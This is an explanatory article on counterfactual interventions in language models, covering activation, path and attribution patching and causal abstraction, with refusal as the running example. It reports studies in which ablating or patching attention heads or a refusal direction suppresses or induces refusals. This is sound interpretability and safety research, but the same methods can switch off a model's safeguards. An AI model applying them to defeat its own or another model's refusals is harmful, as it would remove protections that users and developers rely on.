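# Counterfactual interventions for finding which internal components cause a language model's refusals and harmful outputs

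## Language models, refusals and causes inside a network

In a counterfactual intervention on a language model, a researcher overwrites one value the model computes internally, lets the computation continue with the new value, and compares the result with the model's normal output. If the output changes, the original value affected the output for that input. Researchers use these experiments to find which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Two behaviours that matter for safety are refusing some requests, as developers train chat models to do, and sometimes writing harmful text despite that training.

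The internal cause matters because a model can give the same refusal for different reasons, and the text of a single refusal isn't enough to tell which one applies. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model refuses a request because of an internal concept of toxicity or because of something correlated with toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. A model that relies on toxicity itself should keep refusing the right requests when the wording changes, while one that relies on the mention of a group will refuse harmless questions about that group and answer toxic requests that don't mention it.

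### From tokens to output scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. A chat model works the same way, but its developers have trained it further on dialogue, and a template places special markers around the user's request. The last marker opens the model's turn, so the logits at that position determine how the reply begins.

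Most current language models are transformers. At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a list of numbers standing for the token (its embedding). Each layer then adds to this vector twice. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two additions as follows, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ when layer $l$ begins:

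$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits. (The equations leave out some normalisation and the encoding of word order.)

Only the attention step moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head weighs the current and earlier positions, collects a mixture of what their streams hold, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step works on one position at a time, using many simple units called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the residual stream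 to an addressable memory, in which heads read from and write to small regions. Because heads and neurons only add to the stream, a researcher can remove or replace one contribution without changing the others already there, though the change will affect what later layers compute.

An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing an input. Activations change with the prompt, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training. A direction is a unit vector $\hat{r}$ in the space of activations, and the dot product $\hat{r}^\top x$ gives the size of an activation $x$ along it. Directions matter because a network often spreads one concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts, so no single neuron represents the concept. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found in 13 open chat models. Here, a component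 is any internal part that can be intervened on: a head, a neuron, a direction, or a learned feature. A learned feature is a direction that a second network has found by breaking activations into a small number of active parts. Mueller and colleagues use "component" more narrowly, mostly for neurons and heads, because these are built into the network and don't have to be searched for.

### What counts as a refusal, and what counts as harm

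A one-sentence reply that only declines is clearly a refusal, but other replies are harder to classify. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studies safety refusals alongside replies to requests that exceed the model's abilities, requests too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that the model turns down by mistake. Other replies evade the question without declining. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the topic or leaving information out. Developers have also begun to make refusals less distinct deliberately. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards a model for helping as far as safety allows and so replaces many flat refusals with redirections and partial answers.

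Whether a reply is harmful is separate from whether it is a refusal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has human annotators grade replies from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counts grades of 3 or higher as harmful. The annotators judge whether the model went along with the request, so malicious code that would never run still counts. Other scorers would label such a reply safe. Arditi and colleagues print a mock weapon recipe with no dangerous content, which their automatic scorer labels safe. They also show why refusal and harm need separate scores. One altered model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round. Their measure doesn't count this as a refusal, and it isn't harmful. Another opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful outline anyway.

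The easiest way to score refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues use twelve, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of them. This works well on ordinary refusals. Joad and colleagues compared it with human labels on 401 replies and found 90.0% agreement, against 96.3% for WildGuard, a classifier built for the purpose. They kept only replies on which the human labelers agreed, which left out the hardest cases. But small differences in typography can make a phrase search miss refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of prompts about North Koreans and about Americans, and its original search pattern missed 20 of 91 refusals because they spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe. All 20 concerned North Koreans, so the error would have cut the measured ratio between the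 two refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

Phrase lists cannot detect harm, so researchers have a second language model, a judge, label each reply. Arditi and colleagues use Meta's Llama Guard 2. Judges are less accurate on text unlike the text their makers tested them on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared several judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under different attacks, and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. That result understates their accuracy in everyday use, because the sample contains only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful. But Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the output could raise the share of harmful replies a judge misses by as much as 0.24. An intervention can also make a model's prose odd, and judges are less accurate on such text.

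A judge model can also score refusals, but it makes errors too. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human annotators found a substantive answer in 27.2% of 500 replies that a small judge model had labelled refusals. A judge built to detect harm is a poor substitute for a refusal detector. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 on fine-tuned Gemma models, where it usually counted fewer needless refusals than phrase matching did.

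Both methods need a finished reply, and a yes-or-no label hides small effects. An experimenter with thousands of components to test wants a number that moves a little when one of them matters a little. The usual choice is a gap between scores at the first token of the reply, in its simplest form

$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}(\text{refusing token}) - \text{logit}(\text{complying token})$$

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares a pool of eight refusing tokens, including "Sorry" and "cannot", with a pool of eight complying tokens, including "Sure" and "Here". Arditi and colleagues instead compare refusing tokens with the rest of the vocabulary. They sum the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a given model's refusals to get $P$, then compute $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. For Llama 3, they use only one refusing token, "I".

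The score gap is limited because it measures only how a reply opens, which doesn't always show whether the model refuses. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability of "I can't" and reports that this opening covers about 88% of refusals in a small Llama model. The method fails in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. *First Token Matters* (2026) finds that "Okay" and similar openers rank highest in these models whether or not they go on to refuse. A real shift in the score can also be too small to change what the model does. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) switched off ten attention heads that favour answer letters in multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The probability of a refusing first token rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05, but the correct letter kept a probability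 of about 0.65. The score gap is best used to find candidate components, which should then be confirmed with full replies.

### Why reading an activation is not enough

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly studied activations with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation $x$ and predicts a label from it, such as whether the request is harmful. A linear probe compares $w^\top x + b$ with a threshold, and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. A good probe shows that the activation contains enough information to recover the label, but not that the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples even though the pond makes no use of it.

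A probe may also detect something other than harmfulness. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested harmful-request probes on an independent set of prompts, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. This suggests that such probes respond partly to alarming vocabulary.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a probe detects are the ones a model uses to answer, though for truth rather than harm. They took a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, under instructions to answer deceptively. They split the activations into learned features and ranked these by how closely each lined up with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.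 Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's output than the shared ones did (a relative shift of 0.24 against 0.05). Most of the probe's strongest features were therefore not main causes of the answer, though they affected it more than random features did.

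Probes and similar readings remain a good source of hypotheses. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) first finds a harm direction at each layer by reading activations, then removes it while the model writes. Only removing these directions showed where they mattered. Refusals fall substantially at the layer the paper's method singles out, but the refusal rate changes by only 5 to 8 percentage points at layers 4 and 30.

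### The network as a causal model

The theory behind these experiments comes from the general study of causation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition in which a structural causal model has two kinds of variables. Exogenous variables come from outside and have a probability distribution over their values. Each endogenous variable $V_i$ has an equation, $v_i = f_i(pa_i)$, that sets its value from the values of its parents, the variables that directly determine it. Drawing an arrow from each parent to each of its children turns the model into a graph. For a language model, the input tokens are exogenous, the activations and logits are endogenous, and the equations are those of the transformer.

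The do operation, written $do(Z = z')$, replaces the function that normally computes $Z$ with the constant $z'$, which cuts every arrow into $Z$. All other equations stay the same, and they determine the values of everything downstream of $Z$.

A toy example shows what intervention adds to observation. Suppose a network computes two internal signals from a request: $H$, which is 1 when the request is harmful, and $W$, which is 1 when it contains alarming words. The output is $Y = H$, where 1 means a refusal. If nearly all the harmful requests in a dataset contain alarming words and nearly all the harmless ones lack them, then $H$ and $W$ are strongly correlated, and a probe on either will predict refusal almost perfectly. The do operation distinguishes them because, on a harmful request, $do(W=0)$ leaves the refusal in place while $do(H=0)$ removes it.

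For real networks the result is usually a matter of degree. Mueller and colleagues express the influence of a component $Z$ on input $x$ as a difference in some output measure $m$, which could be any of the refusal or harm scores above:

$$m(x) - m(x \mid do(Z = z'))$$

The first term comes from the ordinary run, in which $Z$ takes its natural value. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who held in 1973 that event B depends causally on event A if B would occur if A did, but not otherwise.

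In most sciences, researchers can't observe the second term. A doctor who gives a patient a drug never sees the same patient on the same day without it, so the doctor has to compare groups that may differ in hidden ways. With a network, a researcher can run the same input twice and change one internal value in the second run. The logits follow deterministically from the input, and greedy decoding makes the choice of tokens deterministic too. Researchers also don't have to infer the causal graph from data because, as McGrath and colleagues put it, the compute graph is the causal graph. With the weights, a researcher can read and overwrite every value in it, which is why outside researchers work mostly on models whose weights have been published.

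With this much control, a researcher can test, for any component and any input, whether the output would have differed if that component had taken another value.

The question leaves open whether the network is causally modular, meaning that one mechanism can change while the others keep working as before. The do operation leaves every other equation in place, but its definition allows one equation to serve several functions at once. The question also doesn't specify what "another value" should be. A researcher can set the component to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to the value it takes on a different prompt, as in activation patching. This choice can change whether the component appears decisive or appears to have no effect.

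## Replacing one internal value

In activation patching, the replacement value comes from another run of the same model. A researcher chooses two prompts that lead to different behaviour, for example a request for help making a bomb and a request for help making a pie. The base input is the prompt the model processes during the test, and the source input is the prompt that supplies the replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that goes like this for refusal:

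1. Run the model on the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt and record the refusal score.
3. Run it on the base prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one.
4. Let every later layer recompute from the altered value, and record the refusal score again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each component of interest.

Dividing the change in score by the gap between the two prompts puts all patches on one scale:

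$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and a recovery of 1 means that patching one component moved the score all the way to its value on the source prompt. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* scores its layer-by-layer patches on a similar scale, but it uses "source" for the prompt the model is running when the patch is applied, so readers need to check which prompt a paper means by "source".

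Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to heads and neurons. They also warn that a patch can raise a logit gap merely by damaging the computation. On a harmless prompt, the model strongly favours a complying token such as "Sure", so damage lowers that token's logit and can be mistaken for a shift towards refusal. Checking the logits of the refusing and complying tokens separately can reveal this.

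### An early run on Llama-2-7b-chat

*Refusal mechanisms*, a write-up from a research mentorship programme, applied the procedure to Llama-2-7b-chat, an early Meta chat model. Each prompt was "Tell me how to make a" followed by one of sixteen harmful objects (such as bomb, gun or virus) or sixteen harmless ones (such as pie, sandwich or teddy bear). Because the objects varied in token length, the experimenters padded the prompts on the left so that the last token of each object lined up. Their score was the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the final position. They ran the harmless prompts and patched in activations from the harmful ones.

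Patching the residual stream had strong effects in two expected places. In early layers at the object's position, the patch replaces the pie with a bomb. In late layers at the final position, it copies over an output the model has already computed. Patching layers 5 to 15 at position 17, an opening bracket in the marker that ends the user's turn, also moved the score towards refusal. This was surprising because the bracket has nothing to do with bombs or pies. With a patch there at layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie but still called it a pie, so the patch had apparently carried over the harmfulness of the request without the bomb.

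Patching single components traced most of this effect to attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads passed the experimenters' threshold. Patching all six at position 17 with their values from a harmful prompt produced only a partial refusal. The model offered to help with the pie but declined to give a recipe with harmful or illegal ingredients. It refused outright once the experimenters doubled the six heads' contributions. In preliminary tests with other prompt templates, four refusal heads appeared every time.

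### Removing a signal and inserting it

Inserting a harmful prompt's signal into a harmless run tests whether the signal is sufficient to start a refusal. The reverse patch, from a harmless prompt into a harmful run, tests whether the signal is necessary for refusal. Researchers often call the first test denoising and the second noising, because they treat the prompt that shows the behaviour as clean and the other as corrupted.

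Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different answers about the same component. Suppose component C triggers refusal only when A and B are both active, and both are inactive on the harmless prompt. Inserting A alone doesn't start a refusal because B is still inactive, but removing either one stops the refusal, so only the necessity test finds A and B. If either one is enough to trigger C, inserting one starts a refusal, but removing one changes nothing because the other still triggers C. In that case, only the sufficiency test finds them.

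The Llama-2 heads behaved as in the second case. In the comments on *Refusal mechanisms*, the experimenters described two reverse tests on harmful prompts. In one, they replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt, and in the other, they ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly both times. They concluded that other pathways can trigger refusal, though self-repair, in which other components change their output to compensate for an ablation, could give the same result.

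The sufficiency test can also mislead, because a late component can pass it merely by carrying forward what earlier layers computed on the source prompt. The final residual stream at the last position, for example, always passes.

Testing each layer with two interventions rules out some layers that only appear to matter. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* applied two complementary interventions at each candidate layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and looked for a layer where both worked. Harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart in layers 6 to 10, where the group averages differed by about 2.4 to 2.5 standard deviations. Layer 7 had one of the widest gaps, but the two interventions did not both work there at any strength tested. Both worked at layer 10.

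The same pair of tests can show whether one group of components drives another. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) swapped the outputs of "detection heads" between harmful and neutral prompts in six models, then measured how much a separate group of "refusal heads" wrote along the refusal direction. In five models, both removing and inserting the harmful signal changed what the refusal heads wrote. Removing it closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, and inserting it closed 39.4% to 70.6%. A shared upstream cause can't explain this, because the swaps changed only the detection heads' output. The detection heads never accounted for the whole gap, so the refusal heads must also respond to something else.

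### Where in the prompt refusal begins

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used sufficiency tests to map refusal across the layers and token positions of a prompt. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", and patched the residual stream from the harmful run into the harmless one, three consecutive layers at a time. They measured the probability of the opening "I'm sorry" after each patch. They also checked whether a full refusal followed, because some patches produced "I'm" and then "happy".

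Patches before the words "bomb" and "cake" can't have any effect, because the two prompts are identical up to there and each position depends only on itself and earlier ones. These positions therefore serve as a built-in control. At the harmful word itself, patches worked from the earliest layers, as expected. At the next token, the question mark, which Hu and colleagues call the refusal onset, patches did almost nothing in early layers and had their strongest effect in the middle ones. The effect then faded over the following tokens and partly returned at the last one. Averages over 40 prompt pairs, aligned on the harmful word, showed the same pattern, and the effective layers became deeper as the tokens got further from that word.

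A second experiment compared patching at the onset with patching at the final token, using 160 prompt pairs in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the Llama model, patching three layers at the onset token triggered refusals on more than 60% of pairs at the best layers, compared with about 30% at the final token. When the patch covered six tokens, the final position worked slightly better than the onset. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the short prompts, in which a six-token window ending at the last token also includes the onset.

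Hu and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its decision to refuse just after the harmful word, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. A patch there might copy over only the information that the request is harmful, leaving later layers to turn it into a refusal, as the Llama-2 patches seem to have done. They acknowledge that their evidence concerns sufficiency and doesn't identify the heads or MLP features necessary for refusal.

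*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harm direction at layer 10 of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. In a single pass, this raised the log-probability of a refusing token by 1.7 as read off at layer 10, but the gain faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Adding the same direction again at every generated token recovered 65% of the refusal effect (confidence interval 50% to 78%). An experimenter who scored only the first pass would have concluded that the direction didn't influence refusal. The two studies used different models and interventions, so their differing results don't contradict each other, but a map of the prompt can miss causes that build up during the reply.

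### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers don't always have a matched prompt to copy from. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, suggests zero ablation for cases with no contrasting pair. The main alternatives answer different questions:

| Replacement value | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the behaviour depend on this component's output at all? | The component may never output zero on a real prompt |
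| Average over a dataset | Does it depend on how the output varies between prompts? | The average may match no real prompt |
| Value from an unrelated input | Does it depend on this prompt's value rather than some other prompt's? | The new value brings in information about the other prompt |
| Value from a matched input | Does it depend on the one thing that differs between the prompts? | The test misses everything the prompts share |

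Mueller and colleagues describe matched inputs as precise but low in recall, meaning that they find components tied to the chosen contrast but miss others the task needs. For example, a component that detects whether the user wants instructions won't show up when comparing a prompt about bombs with one about pies, because both ask for instructions. Zero and average ablations find more of the components the task needs, but also find others that matter for incidental reasons.

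*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. An average is usually closer to the component's normal values, but the test can fail if the average comes from the wrong dataset. If every prompt in the dataset is harmful, the average still represents harm, and replacing the component's value with it will leave refusal intact. Values from unrelated inputs are ones the component actually produces, but each one adds noise. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts when ablating a layer, and found that the results worked on average but varied substantially between prompts.

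Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the choice matters so much. Replacing a value can hurt the model in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals it never met in training. An ablation is supposed to measure deletion. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component $\mathcal{A}$ with the constant that disturbs the model's outputs least on average:

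$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the normal output, $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a)$ is the output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. Setting the component to zero, its average or its value on a random prompt deletes just as much, because none of these values depends on the current input. Any extra damage from these replacements must therefore come from spoofing.

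Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, substituting the optimal constant did only 11.1% as much damage as substituting zero, 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as a value from a random prompt. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the damage measured by the usual ablations. The optimal constant also gave a ranking of components similar to the one from matched inputs (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero).

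When the method is applied to refusal, the dataset has to include prompts the model answers. If it contains only harmful prompts that the model always refuses, the least disruptive constant is one that signals harm. The harm-detecting component would then look unimportant, even if every refusal depended on it.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

An intervention changes one value and holds the rest of the network fixed, but "fixed" can mean two things. Later components can keep their equations and recompute from the new value, or they can keep the values they had before. A small example shows how much this matters. Let $A$ be 1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, let $B$ depend on $A$, and let the model refuse when a margin is positive:

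$$B = 2\max(0, A - 0.5), \qquad \text{margin} = A + 3B - 2$$

The margin is 2 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one. Patching values from the harmless prompt into the harmful run gives these results:

| Patch | $A$ | $B$ | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| $A$ to 0, $B$ recomputes | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| $A$ to 0, $B$ frozen | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $B$ to 0, $A$ unchanged | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

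With $B$ free to recompute, $A$ is necessary for the refusal. With $B$ frozen, the model still refuses, and $A$ looks dispensable.

McGrath and colleagues define three effects of changing a component $A$ in a language model. The total effect is the change in the output when everything after $A$ recomputes (here −4). The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components keep their original values (here −1). The indirect effect is the change in the output when $A$ keeps its original value but the components after it take the values they would take if $A$ had changed (here −3). Ordinary activation patching measures total effects.

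The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the margin is a sum of $A$ and $B$, but they don't always. If the margin were $4AB - 2$, it would still be 2 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one. Patching $A$ with $B$ frozen would change it by −4, and so would patching $B$ alone, yet the total effect would also be −4. When two components work only together, patching either one can produce the whole effect, so there's no unique way to divide the effect between them.

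The names also depend on where the causal chain begins. Mueller and colleagues would call the −4 an indirect effect because they start from the prompt and ask how much of its influence passes through $A$. McGrath and colleagues start from $A$ and call the same quantity a total effect.

Only attention moves information between positions, so only components at the final position can directly affect the next token's logits. The six Llama-2 heads at position 17 could therefore affect the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure" only through later heads.

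### Patching a path

Path patching changes the value that one component passes to another while every other connection keeps its original value. In the toy example, patching the path from $A$ to $B$ means computing $B$ as if $A$ were 0, then using that value of $B$ in a run where $A$ is still 1, and the margin falls to −1. Patching the direct path from $A$ to the output gives a margin of 1.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the technique for attention heads. The experimenters first store activations from the original prompt and from an altered one. They then rerun the original prompt with one head, the sender, set to its altered value and every other head frozen, and record what a chosen receiver would have computed. In a final run, they give the receiver that recorded value and let everything after it recompute. The MLP layers still recompute while the heads are frozen, so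 a "direct" path in this method bypasses other attention heads but may pass through MLPs.

Path patching can separate two structures that look the same when whole components are patched. Component A might affect refusal only through component B, or it might affect refusal directly while B takes input from A and amplifies or dampens the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that only the second structure has a direct path from A to the output.

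The technique can also test an account of a whole behaviour. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) states a hypothesis as a list of the paths that matter. The experimenters feed a different input through every other path and measure how much the output changes. If the list is complete, the output shouldn't change. They tested induction, in which a model sees a repeated token and predicts whatever followed it last time. In a small two-layer model, the textbook account of induction explained only 28.2% of the behaviour of two heads. Adding further short paths through the first layer raised this to 48.6%, which still left more than half unexplained.

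The number of paths grows quickly with the number of components. Automatic circuit discovery, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, works backwards from the output and patches one connection at a time. If patching a connection changes the score by less than a set threshold, the method discards it. Otherwise, it keeps the connection and moves on to those that feed into it.

### Estimating every patch at once

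Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If $a$ is a component's activation on the base prompt and $a'$ its activation on the source prompt, then

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top \nabla_a m$$

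The gradient $\nabla_a m$ measures how fast the score changes as the activation starts to move, and the estimate assumes this rate stays constant up to $a'$. Estimating the effects of all components together takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation used to compute gradients in training. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same formula to connections between components, with the same amount of computation.

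In the toy example, attribution patching overestimates one effect and underestimates the other. On the harmful prompt, a small change in $A$ changes the margin by seven times as much, once directly and six times through $B$. Attribution patching therefore predicts that setting $A$ to 0 will change the margin by −7, but the true change is −4. On the harmless prompt, $B$ doesn't respond to small changes in $A$, so the predicted effect of inserting $A$'s value from the harmful prompt is +1, but the true effect is +4. The true margin after this change is 2, a refusal, but the estimate puts it at −1.

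The second error is more dangerous in a search because it makes the search miss a component that matters. Kramár and colleagues found it in real models, mostly where attention weights had reached a flat region of the softmax and the gradient was close to zero. They also found components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating either effect can make the estimated total far too small. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and blocks the gradient through one layer at a time to expose these cancellations.

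The errors can be large. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with exact patches on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7.4% to 68.7% of the spread between true effects, and it was generally worst on factual recall. In one GPT-2 task, a head that ranked 7th by exact patching came 27th by attribution patching. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network bends the patch's effect, and correct for it with a second-order term:

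$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

$H$ contains the second derivatives of the score. The correction moved the misplaced head up to 12th and cut the smallest of the 14 errors from 7.4% to 0.6%. But on one task in Pythia-410M, a small research model, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. A single correction would not help at all in the toy example, because the margin has a sharp corner and its second derivative is zero at both ends.

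Errors of this kind may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that the errors were consistent enough to predict from a small number of exact patches.

Zhang and Wang tested tasks involving names, facts and number comparisons, not refusal, so their error rates may not apply to refusal. It is safer to use attribution patching as a screen. Kramár and colleagues patch the top-ranked components exactly to remove false positives, then patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large an effect the screen could have missed.

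## Matching the network to a high-level causal model

Patching can show that a component affects refusal without showing what its value represents or how later layers combine it with other values. A researcher can write a proposed explanation as a small causal model with named variables, called the high-level model. This model predicts what should happen when one of its variables takes a new value, and the researcher can test the prediction by patching the network.

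A Stanford AI Lab introduction to the method uses arithmetic as an example. A network adds three numbers correctly, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two to get an intermediate sum, then adds the third. The base input is [1, 3, 5], which totals 9, and the source input is [4, 5, 6], which totals 15. The intermediate sum is 4 for the base and 9 for the source. The researcher copies the activation suspected of holding this sum from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right and the activation does hold the sum, the network should now output 9 + 5 = 14, so getting 14 supports the hypothesis. Neither input gives 14 by itself, so the patch can't have worked by copying over a finished answer.

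### A rule for refusal

Suppose a chat model seems to refuse harmful requests except when the user wants protection from the harm. As a high-level model, this becomes

$$\text{Refuse} = \text{Harmful AND NOT Defensive}$$

Harmful is true when an answer could help someone do harm, and Defensive is true when the user wants protection. The base prompt is "How do scammers get into people's bank accounts? I want to protect my grandmother's." Both variables are true, so the rule predicts an answer. The source prompt is "How do I bake bread?" Both variables are false, and the rule again predicts an answer.

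If only Defensive is swapped, Harmful keeps its value from the base prompt (true), Defensive takes its value from the source prompt (false), and the rule predicts a refusal. To test this, the researcher takes the activation thought to hold Defensive from the run on the bread prompt and patches it into the run on the bank prompt. Activation patching is called an interchange intervention when the researcher compares its result with a high-level model's prediction.

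The bread prompt is a good source because the model answers it, so neither run contains a refusal to copy. "How do I get into a stranger's bank account?" also has Defensive false, and the rule predicts the same result with that prompt as the source. But the model refuses it, so a patch that only copied the decision to refuse would pass the test.

The swap can also distinguish the rule from an alternative that produces identical replies. In this alternative, the network computes a single variable, Risky, which already takes the user's purpose into account, and refuses whenever Risky is true. Risky is false for both the bank prompt and the bread prompt, so if the network keeps only this variable at the layer under test, no swap between the two prompts should produce a refusal.

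Using two sources makes the test stricter. Suppose the base prompt is "How do I protect my skin from the sun?", which is harmless and defensive. The intervention takes the value of Harmful from the bank prompt and the value of Defensive from the bread prompt. The rule then predicts a refusal, although the model would answer all three prompts without the intervention.

### From one swap to causal abstraction

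Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definitions. Call the network $\mathcal{L}$, for low-level, and the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$. For a source input $s$ and a set of variables $\mathbf{X}$ in either model $\mathcal{M}$, an interchange intervention fixes $\mathbf{X}$ at

$$\mathsf{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}}\big(\mathsf{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_s)\big)$$

$\mathsf{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_s)$ gives all the values the model computes on $s$, and $\mathsf{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}}$ selects the values of $\mathbf{X}$ from them. The model then processes the base input with $\mathbf{X}$ fixed at these values.

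An alignment between the two models gives each high-level variable $X$ a set $\Pi_X$ of low-level variables and a function $\pi_X$ that translates their values into a value of $X$. The sets do not overlap, and the rest of the network is left unassigned. In the refusal example, $\Pi_{\text{Defensive}}$ might be the output of one attention head at one token position, and $\pi_{\text{Defensive}}$ would translate that output into true or false.

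For interchange interventions, the researcher only has to choose the sets and say how the inputs and outputs of the two models correspond. The remaining translations follow from the prompts. If the rule makes Defensive true for a prompt, then the activation that prompt produces in $\Pi_{\text{Defensive}}$ counts as "true". The translation is undefined for activations that no prompt produces, so the rule can't be used to predict the effect of, say, doubling a head's output, an intervention used in the Llama-2 experiments. The alignment fails if two prompts produce the same activation in $\Pi_{\text{Defensive}}$ but have different values of Defensive.

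$\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ under an alignment when

$$\tau\big(\mathsf{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathsf{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ on the network that has a high-level counterpart $\omega(i)$. The function $\tau$ applies all the translations $\pi_X$ at once. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and carries it out in the high-level model. The high-level model is an abstraction if both routes always lead to the same place. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement doesn't by itself show where the network represents each high-level variable. The separate sets $\Pi_X$ supply that information, and with them the relation is called constructive abstraction.

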